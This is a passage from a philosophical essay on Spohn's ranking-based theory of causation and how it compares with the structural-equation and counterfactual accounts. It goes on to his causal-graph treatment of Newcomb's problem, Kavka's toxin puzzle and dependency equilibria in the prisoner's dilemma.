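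They also disagree about whether the causes of a cause are causes of its effect. *If Oswald had not killed Kennedy* (Rott 2016) gives an example in which John Hinckley's shot at Ronald Reagan made an agent throw himself in front of the president, which saved Reagan's life. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the shot caused the agent's leap and the leap caused Reagan's survival, but the shot did not cause his survival, because without a shot he survives whatever the agent does. Spohn defines causation as transitive, so he has to count the shot as a cause of the survival, but he denies that such cases refute him. Most people would probably side with Halpern and Pearl here.

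A larger issue is whether causation can be defined without causal terms. Pearl starts from equations that already express general causal knowledge and works from them to particular causes. Those who follow this order point out that reductive definitions have repeatedly met counterexamples, and that Cartwright's circle seems to rule them out in principle. They aim to clarify causation without reducing it to something else. Spohn objects that the equations themselves need explaining. Pearl explains them by what would happen under interventions, but Spohn still finds it mysterious what makes such counterfactual statements true.

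Cartwright (2017), in *Big Systems Versus Stocky Tangles*, questions whether Spohn's alternative fits scientific practice. Experimenters hold fixed the other causes of an effect, not its entire past, and no two trials could share an entire past. She also thinks that the circle may be less vicious than it looks. If every causal claim about an effect depends on the other causal claims about it, the claims constrain one another, and scientists often use such consistency constraints successfully.

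Woodward raises a similar practical worry in Woodward and Spohn (2019), *Exchange on Spohn's Laws of Belief*. Spohn replies that Woodward follows the order in which we find out about causes, whereas he himself follows the order in which we define them. In experiments we do hold only the other causes fixed, but we are often wrong about what they are, and only the whole past is guaranteed to include them all.

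The same distinction underlies their dispute about general and particular causes. Woodward notes that there is overwhelming evidence that smoking contributes to lung cancer, but that it may be very hard to confirm that thirty years of smoking caused Jones's cancer. Spohn answers that a general causal claim can only be a generalisation or an average of particular ones, so a definition must start with the particular claims. He concedes that this account of general causation may be too crude. Someone who starts from general claims has to explain instead what they imply about Jones.

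Finally, Pearl counts causal relationships among "the fundamental building blocks" of physical reality. For Spohn, causation depends in the first instance on somebody's ranks, since he agrees with Hume that we never observe necessity itself. Woodward thinks it is confused to say that we project causation onto the world, and that idea does seem to imply that there would be no causes without minds. Spohn calls the implication absurd and denies that it follows from his view. He accepts that Pearl's view fits common sense better and that structural models are much closer to what scientists do. But he claims that starting from belief gives him a definition free of causal terms and a better treatment of difficult cases.

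### Overdetermination and trumping

In David Lewis's original analysis, A causes C if C would not have occurred without A, or if a chain of such dependencies leads from A to C. This fails when another cause would have produced the effect anyway. For example, if a prince sings and plays the mandolin, and either alone would have woken the princess, then neither seems to be a cause, because she would have woken without it. Lewis considered describing the effect and the intermediate steps in more detail, so that a princess who hears both, for instance, wakes in a slightly different way. He called the cases that this does not resolve "spoils to the victor", because he thought we have no firm opinions about them.

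Spohn thinks that our opinions are firm enough and that both performances woke her. He offers the ranks in the first row below. The second row covers a case Jonathan Schaffer called trumping. A major (A) and a sergeant (B) both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance (C). The soldiers obey the higher officer when orders conflict, so they seem to advance because of the major's order, not the sergeant's.

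| Two-sided rank of C given | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Trumping | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, the song raises the rank of the princess's waking from 1 to 2 when the mandolin is playing, and the mandolin does the same when the prince is singing. Each is an additional cause because it strengthens a belief the observer would have held anyway. If the princess slept through both, two things would seem to have gone wrong, which is at least twice as hard to believe as one failure.

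In the second row, the major's order raises the rank of the advance from 1 to 2 when the sergeant shouts, so it is an additional cause. The sergeant's order makes no difference when the major shouts, since the rank is 2 either way, but it would have been a cause if the major had kept silent. These ranks fit the story because it is harder to believe that soldiers would disobey a major than a sergeant.

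Lewis could not copy this solution, because it relies on degrees of belief and truth has no degrees. He looked instead at how the soldiers' behaviour would vary with the orders. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, but they would have ignored the same order from the sergeant. Spohn sees no reason why trumping should require orders with more than two possible values. Structural equations have a similar limitation. If each officer either shouts "Advance!" or stays silent, the soldiers' equation has the same form as the equation for the forest fire, and both orders are causes under the 2005 definition.

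But Spohn's solution depends on fine judgements. Suppose an observer finds it even harder to believe that soldiers would ignore both officers than that they would ignore the major alone, and so sets the first entry in the second row to 3. The sergeant's order then also becomes an additional cause. The story about rank and obedience hardly rules this out. Spohn recalls being unsure about some cases of this type, such as a world in which any two wizards who cast spells on the same day happen to cast the same one.

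### Can ranks be objective?

If causes depend on ranks and ranks belong to a believer, two people can disagree about a cause without either being wrong. Spohn tries to avoid this by linking ranks to statements that are true or false. For any ranking function, he collects the sufficient and necessary direct causes and turns each into an ordinary conditional. For the causal chain in the first section, the resulting law amounts to four statements: if A then B, if not-A then not-B, if B then C, and if not-B then not-C.

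Many ranking functions yield the same law, so Spohn picks the one that counts violations. If A and C occur without B, the first and fourth statements are false, so this course of events has rank 2, as in the table for the chain. Since the law and the ranking function determine each other, the ranking function can count as true whenever the law is. This requires that a version of the principle that events have causes holds and that every direct cause comes immediately before its effect, so the frame may not skip any steps.

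The method fails for additional causes. When an observer would expect C with or without A, the law contains only the statement that C follows from the rest of the past, which doesn't show whether A contributed. The princess and soldiers examples both yield the law that C occurs if and only if A or B does. If C fails to occur, that is one violation however many causes it had, so counting violations replaces both rows of the table with 1, 1, 1, −1. Neither A nor B is then a cause when both are present, which is the difficulty Lewis faced.

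Spohn accepts this result. He says that, objectively, one has to ask how trumping works and describe the case in more detail, perhaps including the soldiers' brains. He claims to have a simple account of these cases and an explanation of our urge to explain them away. This position is reasonable, but it limits his advantage over Lewis to causation as a believer sees it.

Others doubt the whole procedure. Cartwright observes that its results are unique only relative to a frame, "which is no objectification at all". Huber, in *Lewis Causation Is a Special Case of Spohn Causation*, calls the attempt "more complicated than successful".

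### Huber's objective ranks

Huber takes ranks to be objective from the start. Lewis held that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. Huber measures closeness with a ranking function and connects closeness to belief through a principle about how a rational person's ranks should follow the objective ones.

On this reading, C depends directly on A by Lewis's test if C would have occurred given A, so τ(C | A) is positive, and would not have occurred without A, so τ(C | not-A) is negative. τ(C | A) is then greater than τ(C | not-A), so A is a reason for C. If we also hold fixed the history up to C except for A, and the believer is certain of the relevant objective ranks, A is a direct cause in Spohn's sense. Both philosophers extend causation along chains, so every cause according to Lewis is also a cause according to Spohn.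 The converse fails because τ(C | A) can be greater than τ(C | not-A) when both are positive, as with the princess and the soldiers. The proof leaves aside Spohn's requirement that causes precede their effects.

Researchers have also added ranks to the structural models themselves. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". In an example from Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a drink, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the intended victim survives. The victim survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard acts, so the equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire. Yet people call the match a cause of the fire and do not call the antidote a cause of the survival.

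Halpern and Hitchcock added a ranking function that grades how abnormal a situation is, and they allowed a hypothetical change only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one. A forest without lightning or arsonists meets this condition. A situation with poison but no antidote is supposed to fail it, but Huber noticed that this situation has rank 1 under their numbers, the same as the actual one, so it is allowed. He repaired the definition by comparing the poison situation with the most normal situation in which the assassin refrains, which has rank 0.

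Huber then asked whether a model needs both equations and ranks. He interprets ranks as distances between possible worlds, and requires that worlds be further away if they violate more equations or violate them earlier in the causal order. He proves that every loop-free model meeting this requirement has a counterpart that contains only ranks and in which exactly the same equations hold. A second constraint ties the ranks to the actual facts. Without it, a world with no match would normally have no lightning either, and we would wrongly conclude that the forest would not have burned without the match. Huber's ranks are objective and replace the equations. But he takes distance between worlds as primitive, and Spohn could again ask what in reality corresponds to it.

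### Counterfactuals about indirect causes

Spohn has his own theory of counterfactuals, based on his definition of a direct cause. On this theory, someone who says "if A had not been the case, B would not have been the case" expresses the belief that, given not-A and the rest of B's past, B does not occur. Rott objects that this gives the wrong result when A is an indirect cause. Anyone who believes that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone accepts that if he had not killed John F. Kennedy, the Warren Commission would not have been established on 29 November 1963. But the commission's past includes the announcement of Kennedy's death, the autopsy and the burial. If we hold all this fixed, we would still expect a commission, even supposing that Oswald did not kill Kennedy.

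Spohn handles indirect causes with chains, so the objection does not affect his definition of a cause. But treating counterfactuals the same way would make them transitive, which they are not. For example, if Hinckley had not fired, the agent would not have thrown himself in front of Reagan, and if the agent had not done so, Reagan would have died. It does not follow that Reagan would have died if Hinckley had not fired.

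Spohn's treatment of interventions suggests another repair, in which we hold fixed only what happened before Oswald's shot. The autopsy and the burial are then no longer held fixed, so we no longer expect a commission. But we also stop holding fixed later events that had nothing to do with the antecedent. If someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, we say that she would have won, which assumes that the coin would have landed the same way. Rott's own proposal keeps such independent events fixed, but he admits that it is circular, because it relies on knowing which events depend causally on the antecedent. A structural model gives the right result in both cases, but only because its equations already specify these dependencies.

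## What does the account contribute to Spohn's decision theory?

Spohn came to causation through decision theory. Someone choosing between actions needs to know what depends on them, and Spohn first defined direct dependence in his dissertation on the foundations of decision theory. He later used causal graphs to revise decision theory, and in doing so reversed his view of its most disputed problem.

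### Decision graphs

A decision graph is a causal graph in which some variables are actions the agent can still choose. The other variables, including her past actions, are simply things that happen. Spohn adds a utility function, which gives each possible course of events a number for how much the agent values it. She should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each course of events given that action.

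Since 1977 Spohn has held that a deliberating agent assigns no probabilities to the actions she is choosing between. She may well believe that she will do what she intends, but this belief follows from her intention and cannot help her form it. His model therefore has a separate probability measure for each available action, covering only the variables that are not under choice.

An arrow into an action variable would show how the action's probability depends on something earlier. Since the model assigns no probabilities to actions, action variables have no parents. The Markov condition then implies that anything that does not causally depend on an action is probabilistically independent of it.

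An outside observer's graph may well contain arrows into the agent's actions. In a well-known example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose half of all people carry the gene, and 90% of carriers smoke but only 10% of non-carriers do. An observer who sees someone smoking raises the probability that she carries the gene from 0.5 to 0.9. But smoking cannot give her the gene. To get the probabilities that should guide her, we delete the arrow from the gene to smoking, drop the factor P(smoking | gene) from the product that gives the probability of a whole course of events, and keep every other factor. The probability that she carries the gene then stays at 0.5 whether or not she smokes.

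This operation is truncation, which Pearl also uses to represent interventions. In 2001 Spohn pointed out that he had already asked in his 1978 book how to turn a detached observer's view into an agent's, and had arrived at "the very same cutting procedure".

### Why Spohn first took both boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player may take either both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if she was forecast to take that box alone.

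In the obvious decision graph, the player's choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow connects the choice and the prediction, so they are probabilistically independent. If the million is in the box with probability q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the predictor's record doesn't affect the comparison.

Causal decision theorists, who evaluate actions by what they cause, usually reach this verdict. In 2001 Spohn still defended it for a single round, and even held that there is no Newcomb problem. Nozick's puzzle requires a prediction that depends on the action probabilistically but not causally, and Spohn's principle about probabilities for actions rules out this combination.

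Spohn had already changed his mind about repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) imagines someone who plays once a day for a hundred days. On the last day she should take both boxes, and a predictor who understands her will leave the opaque box empty. Nothing she does on the ninety-ninth day can change that, so she should take both boxes that day too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. She ends up with $100,000, while a player who reliably takes one box gets $100 million. Spohn found this absurd. Because the reasoning starts from a single choice on the last day, he reconsidered the single case.

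When asked why they are not rich, two-boxers usually reply that rational people can do nothing if someone rewards irrationality. By 2012, Spohn had also lost patience with this reply, which sounded self-pitying to him.

### Adding a decision node

The obvious decision graph omits the cause of the action. A rational agent acts because of her state of belief, desire and intention, which Spohn represents by a decision node. Each action has exactly one decision node as its parent, but a decision node can also have other effects. For example, people's intentions show in their faces and gestures before they act.

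The philosopher Ellery Eells had already drawn such a graph in 1982. In his version, some unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction. An agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about this factor from what she does. Her action is then no evidence about the prediction, and she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision itself causes the prediction. His argument has four steps:

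1. Draw arrows from the decision node to the action and to the prediction. Both point forward in time.
2. Drop the decision node from the frame. This reduction leaves an arrow between the action and the prediction, because they have lost their common cause.
3. Let this arrow run from the action to the prediction.
4. Truncate the graph by deleting all arrows into the action. The new arrow survives because it leads out of the action.

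The resulting arrow points from a later action to an earlier prediction. But Spohn does not believe in backward causation, and he takes the arrow to mean only that the two have a hidden common cause.

With the arrow in place, the player uses the probability of each prediction given her action. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, the expected values are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
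- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With the arrow, one-boxing has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Without it, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more even if the predictor is almost infallible.

This calculation looks like evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. Spohn denies that he has abandoned causal decision theory. He still advises the person who may carry the smoking gene to smoke if she wants to. He then considers a case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person who knew this would not want to smoke, and so would not smoke. For Spohn, a correlation between an action and something it does not cause matters only if the agent's own decision produces the correlation.

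He finds the same structure in Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scan will check her intention, and she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. By noon, drinking can only make her ill. Since she knows this in advance, it seems that she cannot sincerely intend to drink.

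Spohn places the decision node before midnight, with arrows to the scan and to the drinking. Deciding to drink brings the money and the illness, and deciding not to drink brings neither, so the agent should decide to drink and then do it. She must not plan to reconsider, because someone who expects to decide again at noon has not yet decided. Spohn finds this case the more convincing one because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

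### Which way does the arrow point?

The third step departs from the ordinary reduction rule, under which new arrows run from earlier variables to later ones. Because the prediction comes before the action, that rule would draw an arrow from the prediction to the action. Truncation would then delete the arrow and leave the two variables unconnected, making two-boxing the better choice again. The reversal therefore depends on Spohn's stipulation about the arrow's direction, which in 2003 he called the crucial step.

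Spohn's reason is that timing should not matter. Suppose that a man's decision to tell a lie makes him sweat beforehand and blush afterwards, and that the lie itself causes neither. Under the ordinary rule, reduction produces an arrow from the sweating to the lie and another from the lie to the blushing. Truncation deletes only the first. The man would then take the blushing into account but not the sweating, although both are side effects of the same decision. Spohn concludes that both arrows must start from the action, even though the arrow to the sweating then runs backwards in time.

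He is right that the two side effects should be treated alike, but we can also achieve this by deleting both arrows, if we truncate the graph first and reduce it afterwards. Truncation cuts the arrow from the decision to the lie, so the decision is no longer a common cause of the lie and anything else. When we then drop the decision node, no arrow appears between the lie and either side effect. In Newcomb's problem, this order leaves the action and the prediction unconnected and favours two-boxing, without any backward arrows.

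Spohn would object that this procedure discards the information about the common cause, although he discards such information himself in the case of the smoking gene. For him, Newcomb's problem is different because the common cause is the agent's own decision. In 2003 Spohn explicitly stated the underlying principle that the best decision may not be a decision to take the best action, and that when the two differ, only the best decision is rational.

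Spohn's treatment of self-knowledge relies on the same principle. He assumes that the agent knows what she has decided, so she learns nothing further about the prediction from her action, as in Eells's graph. Spohn avoids this result by removing her certainty about her decision, along with the decision node, before he calculates expected utilities. In effect, he compares deciding on one box with deciding on two.

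So the direction of the arrow in the smaller graph expresses Spohn's principle but does not support it. A two-boxer can agree that an agent is better off being committed to one box before the prediction, and still deny that this makes it rational to leave $1,000 behind once the prediction has been made.

### Committed all along

Even if we accept the principle, the decision must come before the prediction, but in the usual story the player hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that deliberation sometimes reveals a commitment the person already had. Most people have never asked themselves whether polar bears live in Africa, yet they have long had a settled view. Similarly, a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and a predictor who has observed her rationality in other matters can infer this. Spohn admits that this sounds strange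 and may be the weak part of his account, but he insists that the account has no other weak part.

His own history shows how serious the weakness is. He defended two-boxing for more than twenty years. A predictor who had examined him in 1990 would presumably have left the opaque box empty, and a change of mind in front of the boxes would have cost him $1,000. Spohn could reply that he was not yet fully rational in 1990, but then his argument does not help a player who works out the right answer only after the prediction. In 2003 he said only that a player *may* see her situation his way, because it is too unclear how the predictor works. The title of the 2012 paper says that causal decision theorists *should* take one box.

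Two later papers on Newcomb's problem discuss his argument, both in a footnote. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) objects that the argument contradicts common sense, since people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. Neal also holds that the problem must allow ample time for thought after the predictor has filled the boxes, and by this standard Spohn has solved a different problem. Without that time, the player's deliberation might influence the prediction, and causal and evidential decision theory would no longer disagree.

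Neal recommends two-boxing when the predictor is only moderately accurate and works from statistical patterns. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the player cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. Causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing, because her choice may be the one that determines the prediction. As in Spohn's graph, a decision precedes the filling of the boxes. But in Neal's case the simulated player actually makes that decision, so his argument need not assume a commitment that the player has never thought about.

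In the other paper, *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) support Spohn, and they call his reasoning the only earlier case for one-boxing that bears directly on theirs. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight, yet a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit bad shots. Likewise, they argue, a rational person's choice has to cohere with the state of mind that the predictor examined, and her psychological make-up is a common cause of both the choice and the prediction.

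If the make-up merely precedes the decision, the graph is Eells's, which Spohn himself thinks favours two-boxing. Viger and colleagues avoid that verdict by treating the decision as a process that includes the interview with the predictor. They also deny that a successful one-boxer would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, since a rational person who took both would have been different at the interview. Two-boxers reject this reasoning because it changes the past to fit the choice.

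*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) offers another way to place a cause before the prediction. Its graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory, but none from her act. An agent can have a general way of deciding long before anyone mentions the boxes, so her decision theory is a more plausible cause than a hidden commitment to one particular choice. But it is less clear that she can still choose her decision theory, as well as her act, when she is standing in front of the boxes.

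### What comes from the theory of causation?

In Spohn's theory of causation, arrows are relative to a frame and to someone's beliefs, so the backward arrow makes sense. Anyone who took every arrow to represent a real influence would have to interpret this one as backward causation and reject the graph.

The relativity to beliefs also explains why each action has only one decision node. The graph represents the agent's own view, and an agent cannot regard a question as settled while planning to settle it again. An observer, by contrast, may see a woman firmly decide to marry her fiancé and two weeks later firmly decide not to.

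The theory of causation does not determine when a decision takes place, or whether to evaluate decisions or actions. The argument doesn't use ranks either, because Spohn weights expected utility by probabilities. He needs the theory of Bayesian nets, which works for both ranks and probabilities, but not his rank-based account of deterministic causes.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's original aim in 2003 was to show that cooperation can be rational in the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, two players, Ann and Bob, each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

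This standard concept treats the players' choices as independent, whereas a dependency equilibrium allows them to be correlated. It is a probability distribution over the players' combined actions in which every action with positive probability maximizes its player's expected utility, given what the other player is likely to do if she takes that action.

For example, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. If Ann cooperates, Bob does so with probability 3/4, and her expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability only 1/4, and her expected payoff is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. Neither action is better for her, and the same is true of Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn shows that there are others, with expected payoffs for each player ranging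 from 1 to 2, and that in the best one both players are certain to cooperate.

Defection then has probability zero, so Ann cannot use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what to expect if she defects. Spohn therefore treats the equilibrium as a limit of distributions in which nothing has probability zero. He says he would prefer to combine probabilities with ranks, but that game theorists are more used to limits.

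A dependency equilibrium looks like a causal loop, as if each player's action influenced the other's. Spohn removes the loop in the same way he removes the backward arrow in Newcomb's problem. He places the mutual influence between the players' decisions rather than their actions, since their states of mind can interact over time before either of them acts. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus that develops the concept for games in general, gives the example of two criminals with a long joint career. They have had many occasions to form linked expectations, and they need not give these up when the police put them in separate cells.

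In 2003 Spohn went further and held that rational players should regard their decisions as linked even if they have never communicated. In an added dialogue, an opponent objects that Ann would do better to break the link and defect. Spohn's spokesman calls this the hardest question, because someone who abandons her commitment in the toxin puzzle or Newcomb's problem lowers her own expected reward, whereas Ann's defection seems to harm only Bob. He suggests that some joint commitments may be irrational for either player to break. He ends by claiming only that one may represent the players as linked, without insisting that cooperation is the only rational choice.

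The link between the two criminals has an ordinary causal history. Strangers have no such history, so their choices could be correlated only because similar causes have shaped how they think. Those causes influence both decisions, like the unknown factor in Eells's graph. For that graph, Spohn's own method recommends the action that gives the better outcome whatever the other player does, which is defection.
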